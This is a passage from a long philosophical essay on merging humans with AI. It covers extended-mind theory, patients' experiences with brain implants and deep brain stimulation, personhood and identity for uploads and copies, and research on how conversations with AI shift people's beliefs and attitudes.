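In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed a looser idea, the "AI extender", meaning an AI that enlarges a person's mental abilities. Margondai and colleagues prefer this to the original test because it does not require automatic endorsement, so a user can check an extender's work and still benefit from it. An extender is also more capable than a notebook or calculator and adapts to its user. As a result, the ability it supports may weaken, the user may come to depend on it, and somebody may manipulate her through it. The idea is useful for judging those risks, but it leaves open whether the added ability belongs to the user or only to the user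 and the AI together.

Clark still favours the extended-mind view overall. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" from whatever non-biological resources are available. The history of writing and arithmetic supports his account of how people think, but it is less helpful in deciding how to regard a resource that does its own composing.

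Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that generative AI differs from both a notebook and a conversation partner. They compare older tools to a potter's clay, which responds to the hands, and AI to clay that predicts what the potter is about to do and starts shaping itself. They call the result "midtention", which is partway between an intention formed within a person and an extension into the world. It happens when an AI's contributions become part of how someone intentionally makes something, and that person still has some sense of being its author.

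In their example, a speaker discussing the philosopher Gilles Deleuze starts to say that his writing is too … but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and she gratefully finishes the sentence with it. The opinion was already hers and the word was the one she wanted, though her colleague supplied it. An AI could constantly supply words in this way.

The smaller the pieces an AI supplies, the more deeply it enters a person's thinking, and the harder its contributions are to notice and therefore to refuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter or a paragraph is still holding a conversation with it. An AI that supplies words or characters while she writes gets further into the process. At the deepest level, an AI would work directly with brain activity, like the headband Naomi Bashkansky imagines.

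Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate why this matters with a diner who is ordering fish on a hot day and can't decide which fresh white wine to have. Her smart glasses, which have scanned the wine list and stored data on her tastes, quietly suggest a Txakoli, a Basque white. She has drunk it before and might have chosen it herself if she had noticed it on the list. Two other wines would have suited her equally well, but the Txakoli's maker had paid for promotion.

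This is a good example because nobody lies to the diner and the glasses use her real preferences. She would probably say that she chose the wine. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo conclude that a sense of authorship does not guarantee that a choice is authentic. An AI with access to her whole history might seem to represent her better, but the company that tunes it could also tune it to its investors' wishes. A waiter might also push an expensive bottle, but she knows that waiters sell wine, whereas the whisper from the glasses reaches her when she expects a thought of her own.

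Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, nevertheless want designers to treat AI as a component of the user. People would keep responsibility for goals and values, while the AI searched for patterns and explored alternatives. To prevent "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without reflection, Gutoreva and colleagues want systems to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. These precautions are sensible, but they work by helping the user see and question what the AI has contributed. People treat a good adviser the same way, which fits poorly with the claim that the AI is part of them.

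### Six people with a seizure predictor

Otto is hypothetical, but a few people have lived with an AI device they could consult at any moment. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six participants in the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Fifteen people received the implant at three Australian centres. Drugs had failed to control their epilepsy, and they never knew when the next seizure would come.

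Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of each patient's brain and ran leads through the neck to a unit below the collarbone. The system learned which patterns of brain activity tended to come before that patient's seizures. It sent forecasts wirelessly to a hand-held device, which alerted the patient with lights and sounds. The patient could then take medication or find somewhere safe. The implant sent no current into the brain, and the patient made every decision.

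Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. Patient 1 could do more of what he wanted, such as playing cricket, but said, "I don't think it changed me as a person". Patients 2 and 5 also reported more confidence. Patient 4 ignored the signals, carried on as before and did not see the technology as an integral part of themselves.

Patient 6 identified much more strongly with her device. She had always hated her epilepsy and blamed it for depression and years of teasing. At first the device seemed "like an alien", but she grew used to having it near her day and night, and compared it to a teddy bear. She could bake and take a bath safely, she slept better, and she made decisions without worrying about what might happen. "It became me," she told the interviewers, and "with this device I found myself". She also said that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues treat this as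 a possible warning sign, because a person who feels able to do anything may be overestimating her abilities.

Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She had had seizures since she was sixteen and had coped by pretending her epilepsy didn't exist. The device was "always beeping and always red", which made that impossible. She used to feel strange only during seizures, but with the device she felt strange all the time. She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and she fell into a depression she recognised from earlier in her life.

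By Clark and Chalmers' conditions, Patient 6's device was about as good a candidate for an extended mind as Otto's notebook, because she kept it close, understood it at a glance and trusted it. Patient 4 had the same equipment but ignored it, so it was not a good candidate. Patient 3 always had the warnings available and seems to have believed them, but they felt like an intrusion. A device can therefore function as a belief without the person accepting it as part of who they are. Patient 6's feeling of unity is good evidence about her narrative identity, but it cannot establish where her mind ends.

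Six interviews can show that such reactions happen, but not how often. Nine of the fifteen patients did not take part, and one of the six who did answered by email. Gilbert and colleagues say that their findings do not generalise, that patients' accounts may be inaccurate, and that they cannot be sure the implant caused the changes. Two of them, Cook and O'Brien, had also worked on the original trial. The device only forecast seizures and offered no opinions or arguments, so the interviews reveal little about what it would be like to share one's thinking with a machine that did.

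Their most debatable recommendation is that it may be permissible to refuse experimental implants to people whose illness already troubles their self-image. They are thinking mainly of Patient 3, but Patient 6 also had a miserable relationship with her epilepsy, so the rule might have excluded the person who gained most. Their other proposal, to prepare patients carefully for changes in how they see themselves, would not exclude anyone.

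Hannah Galvin, another Australian participant in the trial, later spoke to reporters under her own name. Epilepsy had ended her hopes of a ballet career, and at 22 she accepted the implant as a chance to get her life back. Euronews (2023) quotes her describing "a weird robot inside of me", and Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* reports that the device went off almost constantly. Her story closely resembles that of the anonymous Patient 3, who may be the same woman, so Galvin can't be counted as a second case.

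### When the company takes the device back

Rita Leggett loved the same implant. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, which includes an interview with her, reports that she felt like an entirely new person and had never before had a self she could trust. "We were calibrated together," she said. "We became one." She lost the device after two years because its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. The Miami Herald explains that investors were uneasy about surgery on the skull and that the battery lasted only three years. Leggett said she would have done anything to keep the implant.

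In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed one participant over six years. Her story matches Leggett's. She felt more capable with the implant, and its removal left her with lasting trauma. Gilbert and colleagues know of no earlier report of such persistent harm after the removal of a brain-computer interface. This is one person's experience, but because the interviews spanned six years, she was unlikely to be describing a brief disappointment.

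If the implant was part of Leggett, removing it starts to look like an amputation. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) argue in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs* that the removal wronged her even if the implant was not part of her. She lost a piece of her mind on the extended view, while on the view that minds stay inside brains, she lost something her mental abilities depended on and suffered great distress. They say both views support a duty to keep such devices working after a trial, although companies usually have no legal obligation to do so unless the trial agreement includes one.

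Their argument is persuasive because we can protect patients without settling the dispute over Otto. Taking away a person's wheelchair is a serious wrong whether or not it is part of her body. The extended view might still affect what a patient can claim. A company could perhaps compensate someone for lost equipment, but money is a much poorer substitute for part of a mind.

Whether a device can become part of someone's self might also affect what counts as consent. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, contrasts a device that its user operates as a tool with one she now experiences as part of herself. Losing a tool is like replacing a faulty keyboard. A patient who agrees before surgery that the device may be removed later is agreeing to give up a tool, and she may not know what it will mean to her by then. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* raises the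 question of whether a manufacturer should still own a device, and the AI that runs it, after they have become part of somebody's body. If an AI shared in someone's reasoning, the owner's rights would include considerable power over how she thinks.

### Does brain stimulation change who people are?

Far more evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes inside the brain deliver electrical pulses. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and are testing it for severe depression. Its usual form involves no machine reasoning, but it acts on the brain directly, whereas the seizure predictor only gave warnings. Stimulation can therefore change a person's moods and desires without giving them new information to consider.

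The worry that deep brain stimulation can change a patient's self dates from three interview studies of Parkinson's patients in the early 2000s. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) reports that some patients no longer recognised themselves, while others became apathetic or hypersexual after treatment. Pugh argues that such changes hardly ever threaten numerical identity, since most of a patient's memories, beliefs and intentions survive, but that they matter because they can disrupt narrative identity.

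Pugh draws here on the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who holds that a life story can make up such an identity only if the person can explain it and it fits the basic facts. In the epilepsy trial, Patient 3's story left out her epilepsy, so it conflicted with the facts even before the implant started beeping. The device made her story more accurate but her life worse, which suggests that accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a machine is good for someone's sense of self.

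Critics think ethicists have relied on too little evidence in claiming that deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, reviewed 77 works from the previous decade. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two contained original quantitative data. Some critics say ethicists have mistaken patients' trouble in returning to ordinary life for changes in personality. Apparent changes may also be due to the disease progressing or to doctors altering the patient's drugs at the same time. These are good reasons to doubt that stimulation often transforms people, though they don't show that it never does.

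Some patients feel that deep brain stimulation restores the person they used to be. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023), in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, interviewed six patients and five of their caregivers before surgery, and five of the patients again at least nine months after stimulation began. Those who benefited felt reconnected with who they were before their illness, though still far from who they wanted to be. One woman noticed "little sparks of who I used to be coming back". A man said he was the person he had been twenty years earlier.

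The caregivers' accounts were more mixed. Christopher's caregiver said he was more like his old self, "just a little bit more self-centred", and put this down to his long illness. Another said the patient had felt unlike herself at times, and linked her manic episodes to adjustments to the stimulation. One patient sometimes spent two or three hours every second night recharging the device and feared that it would dominate her life.

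Interviewing people before and after surgery makes this study more informative than one that relies on hindsight. Its weakness is that patients and caregivers make comparisons with an old self they may not remember well. The patients had been diagnosed an average of eighteen years earlier, and one caregiver admitted before the operation that it was hard to remember what his partner's personality had been. People who say that the old self has returned may partly mean that the patient is now happier and easier to live with.

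Patients and their families often disagree about whether a change is welcome. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who had far fewer symptoms after deep brain stimulation and preferred her more "normal" self. Her family worried because her political and religious views had also changed. Her approval doesn't fully resolve their worry, since the stimulation might have altered what she approved of. But their unease doesn't show that the new views weren't hers, because families are often just as uneasy when a relative's beliefs change without brain stimulation.

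## Would merged humans still fit our idea of a person?

Someone could survive a merger and still leave us unsure how to apply the word "person". Suppose Dave comes through all 100 operations as himself, then links his silicon brain to his wife Ruth's so that they exchange the day's memories every evening. Both are alive and well, but if one witnesses a car crash, both will sincerely say by bedtime that they saw it. Conversely, if Dave died during the operations and somebody new woke up in his place, the newcomer would be an ordinary person.

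### Three accounts of a person

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, thought of a person much as we have so far, as a rational, self-aware being that answers for its acts. He called "person" a forensic term because we use it to settle who deserves reward or punishment. Locke thought that if a prince's soul moved into a cobbler's body and kept its memories, the result would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for the prince's acts, although the neighbours would still see the cobbler.

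Locke didn't think a person had to be human. He retold a traveller's tale of a parrot in Brazil that answered a prince's questions sensibly, and said that a race of such parrots would be rational animals but not men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* interprets this as allowing for non-human persons, so having a silicon brain would not by itself stop someone from being a person.

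In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act, rather than in their ability to reason. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain this with his example of two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wishes the craving would not move him to act. The other has never considered whether he wants to act on it. Frankfurt calls the second man a "wanton", someone who may be very clever at getting what he wants but has no view about what should move him. Frankfurt also counts animals and young children as wantons.

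Marya Schechtman's 2014 book *Staying Alive*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that to be a person is to live a "person life". Such a life depends on someone's own capacities, on what she does with other people, and on institutions such as schools, courts and the registration of births. An interviewer in niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative* observes that Schechtman's earlier theory required people to be able to tell their own story, but her newer one does not. Other people's stories about someone also count. For a baby or a person with Alzheimer's disease, they may be the only ones that matter, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Staying Alive*.

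People with today's implants and people who talk to a chatbot all day fit all three accounts. The doubtful cases are uploads and people whose implants would take part in their reasoning.

Most of these merged humans would meet Locke's conditions. A woman whose implant stored every memory could answer for much more of her past than the rest of us can. The difficulty is memories of things she never did. Locke admitted that he couldn't rule out one mind experiencing another's deed as its own, and he trusted God not to let anyone be punished through such a mistake. People who exchanged memories would have to trust the software to keep track of whose memories were whose. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) gives an anecdote that hints at the problem, though it involved no implant. Artists in Berlin reconstructed a woman's life from five years of her Google searches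 and had an actress perform it. When the woman met the actress, she ended the meeting because she could no longer separate her own memories from the performance.

By Frankfurt's standard, an implant might help someone if it suppressed a craving for cigarettes that she wished she didn't have. But it might harm her if it settled every conflict between her desires before she noticed it. She would then have no occasion to care which desire won, and after twenty years she might have stopped caring. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), a pair of letters by advocates of enhancement, the sociologist James Hughes asks when modifying one's brain amounts to selling oneself into slavery. An implant that settled all these conflicts seems a plausible example, even if every desire it favoured were harmless.

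Uploads fit Schechtman's account least well. She thinks of a person as a combination of biological, psychological and social characteristics, and an upload has lost the biological ones. But a woman who uploaded at fifty would already have had a childhood, and her sister could still ring her on Sundays. Much would depend on whether other people still treated her as a person, for instance by letting her own a flat or give evidence in court. If the theory makes her status depend on their goodwill, that is a weakness, because slave-owning societies denied such treatment to millions of people who were nonetheless persons.

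### How many people are there?

Suppose Ruth steals a painting on Monday while Dave is at the dentist, and that evening each receives a copy of the other's memories. Locke held that whoever is conscious of a past action as their own is the person who did it. By that rule, each of them stole the painting and went to the dentist, so they are one person who was in two places at once. Locke might have accepted this, since he thought that one consciousness acting in two bodies would be one person.

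But on Tuesday Dave wants to return the painting and Ruth wants to sell it. They remember the same Monday and still disagree, which suggests that they are two people. It seems better to say that Dave vividly remembers something he didn't do, and that only Ruth should go to prison. Torres predicts that uploaded people who could share their memories, experiences and personality traits would merge into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind". Shared memories wouldn't be enough for that. If Dave and Ruth also came to want the same things for the same reasons, and made every decision together, it would be much harder to say why they were still two people.

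Schechtman would count people by counting the targets of our dealings with them. She writes that she doesn't have a moral son, an animal son and a psychological son, because the boy she feeds is the boy she tells off. Her reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that we can also take an interest in a string quartet as a single thing, though it has four people in it. Likewise, even if friends always dealt with Dave and Ruth as a unit, the two might be a very close duet rather than one person.

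Copying makes it even harder to count people. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious AI neighbour called Shriya who pays for a yearly backup. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a copy made five months earlier. She has to retake her knitting course, but this is very different from ordinary death. It would be much more like death if the last backup dated from when she was five.

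Schwitzgebel says the same about imperfect copies. People change in small ways from day to day, so a slightly altered copy of Shriya, one of his AI characters, would still be Shriya, while a very different copy would only resemble her. He concludes that "death" and "same person" would become matters of degree, and that we would need new words and customs. Uploaded humans would raise the same problems.

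Those customs would be easier to devise for promises than for crimes. The old Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, and the new one, who remembers nothing after March, dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should go, but that a promise made five years after the backup might not bind her. If a second Shriya had been living separately since March, nobody would blame her for a crime the first one committed in July, so the restored Shriya can argue that nobody should blame her either. A commenter on the post objects that, under this rule, anyone content to continue as her own backup could rob a bank and then switch. Elections would need protection too, because a candidate could otherwise copy her supporters the night before. Allowing one vote per original would prevent that, but after ten years of separate lives the copies would have a strong claim to their own votes.

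Karpus and Strasser apply the idea of degrees to digital replicas, which are chatbots or robots that imitate a particular person. Strasser and others trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, with his consent. Even experts struggled to tell the model's answers from Dennett's, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. The team deleted the replica after Dennett died, as agreed with him.

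Karpus and Strasser follow Parfit in treating survival as a matter of degree, and suggest that such a replica might carry a "sliver" of someone's personhood. This depends on whether a psychological connection requires consciousness. If it doesn't, an unconscious replica could extend a person; otherwise, it could only pass that person's beliefs on to other people, as a book can.

They accept that, on this view, a small part of an author might live on in any reader who sincerely adopts the author's beliefs, and they wonder whether this is absurd. It certainly stretches the meaning of "live on". A reader whom Dennett convinced shares one of his opinions, but nobody would thank her for his books or expect her to keep his promises. A chatbot that can only say what he would probably have said is more like a very good portrait of him than a part of him.

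### Whose act was it?

We usually assume that an intention belongs to one person, who can answer for it. A brain interface with shared control could make that doubtful. Suppose Tom, who is paralysed, has an implant that moves a robotic arm. His brain signals are noisy, so software guesses what he is reaching for and helps to steer. In a simple design, the arm's velocity is a weighted average:

v = (1 − α) × h + α × m

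Here h is the velocity the software decodes from Tom's brain, m is the velocity it calculates for the goal it has guessed, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1.

Suppose α is 0.8 and the arm knocks hot tea over a visitor. Tom's share of the blame depends on who supplied the aim, which the formula doesn't measure, so we shouldn't simply set it at 20%. If he meant to scald the visitor and the software only steadied his swing, the act is entirely his, just as power steering doesn't excuse a driver who runs somebody down. If he wanted a biscuit and the software guessed wrongly and pulled the arm into the mug, he is probably blameless, even if α was only 0.2 and most of the motion came from him.

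Now suppose Tom is angry with the visitor and for an instant feels like throwing the tea. Most people have had such impulses and let them pass, but the software treats this one as a command, and the arm throws the mug. If Tom remembers the anger and the throw as his own, Locke's account would make him answerable. Frankfurt's distinction gives a fairer result, because Tom had the desire but never wanted it to move him, and the machine acted on it before he could object. He might still be negligent if he knew that the arm did this and kept using it around hot drinks.

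In the hardest case the AI also supplies the desire. Suppose an implant has learned that Tom feels better when he stands up for himself, and it gives him an urge to tell the visitor to leave. Tom notices the urge, approves of it and speaks. Frankfurt held that an addict who is delighted with his addiction takes the drug of his own free will, even though the craving would have made him take it anyway. By the same reasoning, Tom's words are his own. That seems right if his approval is independent of the device, since people often act on a friend's suggestion and take responsibility for what they do. But as with beliefs taken from an implant, his approval is much weaker evidence that the words are his own if the device has spent years shaping what he approves of.

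The device's maker would share the responsibility. Karpus and Strasser argue that the designers and producers of digital replicas are partly responsible for what the replicas do, and the case is at least as strong for the makers of a machine that acts through somebody's body. The practical problem would be evidence. Locke observed that courts punish a drunkard for deeds he can't remember because they can prove he did them, but he can't prove he was unconscious of them. Tom would be better placed if his implant kept a log of which signals came from him, but the manufacturer, which would have a stake in the verdict, would probably hold that log.

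### Would everyone still be equal?

We now give every person the same basic moral status, however talented or virtuous they are. The philosopher Nicholas Agar fears that radical enhancement, which would raise someone's abilities far beyond what is possible for humans today, could change this. A review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his reasoning. A rescuer who can save only one from a burning building should save a person before a cat, because the person has higher moral status. A being with vastly greater moral insight might rank as far above us as we rank above cats, and rescuers would then have to save this "post-person" first. Post-persons might also sacrifice ordinary people for important goals, as researchers now sacrifice animals to study cancer.

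The reviewer replies that post-persons might agree with the philosopher Peter Singer that humans have underrated animals, and so treat all lesser beings better. Perhaps they would, but someone who is very kind to cats would still save a child before a cat. A better reply is that moral status may work like a pass mark. Agar accepts that a moral slacker today has the same rights as a saint. If being able to reason and answer for one's acts is enough for full moral status, someone a thousand times better at both need not have a higher status.

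The order in which people are rescued is also an unreliable guide to their status. Schwitzgebel imagines firefighters who can save either two ordinary humans or two AI people with backups from seven months ago. He thinks they should probably save the humans, who would otherwise lose everything. By that rule, merged humans with backups would be rescued after people without them, even if nobody thought them inferior. He worries that this would be unfair, because people with backups would not have fully equal rights if health services always gave priority to irreplaceable people.

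Equal status might give ordinary people little protection. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, reports Agar's argument that posthumans could be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees, so neither side could treat the other as an equal. People who expected to live for centuries might also find reasons to test risky treatments on people who didn't. Hughes hopes that humans, chimpanzees and posthumans will share common rights, but Agar replies that chimpanzees don't have them yet. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* argues that posthumans could have dignity too. He may well be right, but ordinary humans would be most at risk. Hughes himself asks whether society should let posthumans remove their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans.

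Torres doubts that ordinary people would ever get to upload, pointing out that the rich already live apart in gated communities and have their own apocalypse bunkers. Bronstein argues that, whatever billionaires' motives, people who can't get treatment for malaria won't be offered enhancement, so they won't get to choose between it and staying as they are. Hughes would deal with unequal access by extending access to more people, as societies have done with literacy and laptops. The rapid spread of chatbots is encouraging for the conversational kind of merger, but brain surgery would be much harder to provide for everyone.

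Wider access would not answer Torres's question about who owns the computers. An uploaded woman would be less secure than a tenant if her host could pause, copy or delete her, however intelligent she was. If she is a person, the law would have to treat the machine that runs her more like her body than like rented storage.

### A new concept or a real loss?

Some of these problems only call for new words. If Shriya's neighbours learned to say that she had "lost five months" rather than died, the change would harm nobody. The five months would still be gone, and her friends could reasonably mourn them. We could also redefine "person" to include wantons, but that would not restore what a woman had lost when she stopped caring which desires moved her.

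When people predict what AI will do to us, they often confuse a change in how we describe ourselves with a real loss. In a 2025 canvass of experts by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% expected mostly negative changes to people's identity and sense of purpose by 2035, and 18% expected mostly positive ones. One contributor predicted that we would no longer think of ourselves as solely human, which might be only a new way of describing ourselves. Another asked what purpose people would find in improving themselves with no hope of competing against a machine, and losing that purpose would be a real loss.

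Agar thinks radical enhancement would be a real loss even if the enhanced life were splendid. He argues that members of one species can properly value experiences that may have no value for members of another, in a passage quoted on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011). His examples in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014) are Jane Austen's novels, which we care about for their insight into human beings, and the human ways in which we love our families. A mind far beyond ours might find both worthless, or value them only as a means to its own ends, so Agar concludes that it would be imprudent for most people to become such a mind. He doesn't claim that posthumans are inferior. He doesn't claim that chimpanzees are inferior either, but he still doesn't think he should become one. He adds that enhancing people gradually would not prevent the loss, just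 as dementia is still bad when it comes on gradually.

Agar illustrates the danger with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a 1956 film in which aliens take over people's minds. The victims keep their memories but adopt the aliens' values, lose the capacity for love and try to convert everyone else. The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* is suspicious of the comparison, because early Christians may have looked much the same to Romans, and civil rights campaigners to segregationists. This is a good warning against treating every unfamiliar value as a loss. But the victims in Agar's example can no longer question their new values, whereas a convert to Christianity could have second thoughts.

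In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes that posthuman goods could be better by our own standards. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe has good reason to think that so much land contains valuable things, and Bostrom thinks we have similar reason to expect valuable lives among the enormous range that only posthumans could live.

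Agar objected that we don't have to accept dogs' values just because dogs have a better sense of smell, so we needn't accept posthumans' values either. Bostrom replied in his 2007 letter that he wasn't asking anyone to defer to dogs or posthumans. He thinks the values we already have give us reason to want abilities we lack. People who want to avoid cancer at seventy would have no reason to stop wanting that at 150. He calculates that without lethal diseases, life expectancy would be about 1,000 years. He also cites David Lewis's theory that, roughly, something is a value for you if you would desire to desire it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On that theory, a man deaf from birth could have reason to want to hear music before he knew what it was like.

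Agar and Bostrom disagree more about enhancing minds than about improving health, because Agar says this argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. Bostrom compares cognitive enhancement to growing up, which transforms a child's mind but isn't a misfortune. He thinks identity would be safest if the changes were gradual and freely chosen, added new abilities without removing old ones, and let the person keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. Agar replies that most children want to grow up, which gives their adult selves some authority over choices they make now, whereas an adult with no plans to become posthuman needn't accept a posthuman's opinion of, for example, her marriage.

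This is a fair reply, but it limits Agar's conclusion. He accepts that adults who expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices by what their future selves will know. His argument therefore supports people who are content to stay human, but it gives someone like Kurzweil much less reason to reject enhancement.

Bostrom's conditions are also incomplete, because they would leave an enhanced man able to read Austen and have dinner with his wife but wouldn't ensure that he still wanted to. Similarly, most adults can still play with building blocks, but few do so for long. Bostrom grants that a man might have good reason to stay human if his wife wanted him to and he was deeply committed to her wishes, but treats this as a special case. Anyone who loves a person with ordinary human abilities has a similar reason for caution, unless the two plan to enhance together.

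In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies discusses a milder conservatism, the view that we should give some preference to what is valuable in our present way of living even when enhancement promises significant benefits. Such a preference would justify refusing an upgrade that made someone find their husband tedious, but it would be a poor reason to refuse one that helped them understand him.

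## How far does talking with AI change what people believe and value?

Parents, teachers and friends change what people care about by talking with them, without any implant, and AI can now talk too. How far AI changes people depends partly on what we count as a change.

A **belief** is something a person takes to be true, such as that the moon landings were faked. An **attitude** is a position for or against something, such as a tax on sugar. A **deep value** is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge other things, such as honesty or loyalty to family.

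A conversation can change a person's beliefs without changing their values. Someone who learns that a charity wastes its money, for example, may stop giving to it but care just as much about hungry children. Researchers have measured changes in beliefs and attitudes in tens of thousands of people who talked with AI. The large persuasion experiments did not measure deep values, so any conclusion about those has to be inferred.

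### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

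The AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of topics, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
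| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuader could win £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only one point more persuasive, which could be chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans.

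The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the conditions, the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds.

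The AI's advantage is narrower than we might expect from a superior machine mind. It could put more facts in front of people, so it didn't need to understand them better than a champion debater does. The advantage is still serious, and people can't remove it by practising. The human persuaders were strangers typing without prepared text, so we can't tell from these experiments whether an AI would be more persuasive than a sister or an old friend.

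In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking with the AI, about three times the 7 pence increase after talking with a canvasser. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Most of those who gave more probably already cared about children and came to believe that their money would help. If so, the AI changed their behaviour by changing a belief and drawing on a value they already had.

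A single conversation can change what somebody signs or pays for that day, but most of these effects fade within a year. In September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. The AI's effect on those people had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors received another £1 four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

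### Facts, true and otherwise

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes AI persuasive in an earlier and much larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the model's size, its training, the strategy in its instructions and how much information it had about the user.

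Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a company can make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger. The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict which of several replies would change a user's mind most. Using it to choose a small open model's replies raised that model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model.

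The best strategy was to give facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out their experiences through sympathetic questions, did worse than the bare instruction. This is a little reassuring about deep values, since the methods aimed most directly at them were among the weakest.

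Personal information added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the popular fear that an AI will find the exact words to persuade each of us. But the models had only a person's stated opinion, their reasons for it and some basic facts such as age and party. An AI that had talked with someone every day for ten years would have information about which arguments had worked on them, whom they trust and when they are tired.

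Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under other strategies to 62% when it was told to use information. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. More likely, they resulted from making so many claims so quickly.

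But users were poor at spotting false claims. In the contest with the debaters, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones.

Chatbots can influence votes as well as opinions on policy. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots shifted opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more in many cases.

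### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

A conversation with AI can weaken someone's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, in a conversation that took about eight minutes. Belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers asked participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. These results challenged psychologists' earlier view that facts were nearly useless against conspiracy theories because believers get a sense of control or belonging from them.

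Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's published analysis had applied participant screening rules inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The drop in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

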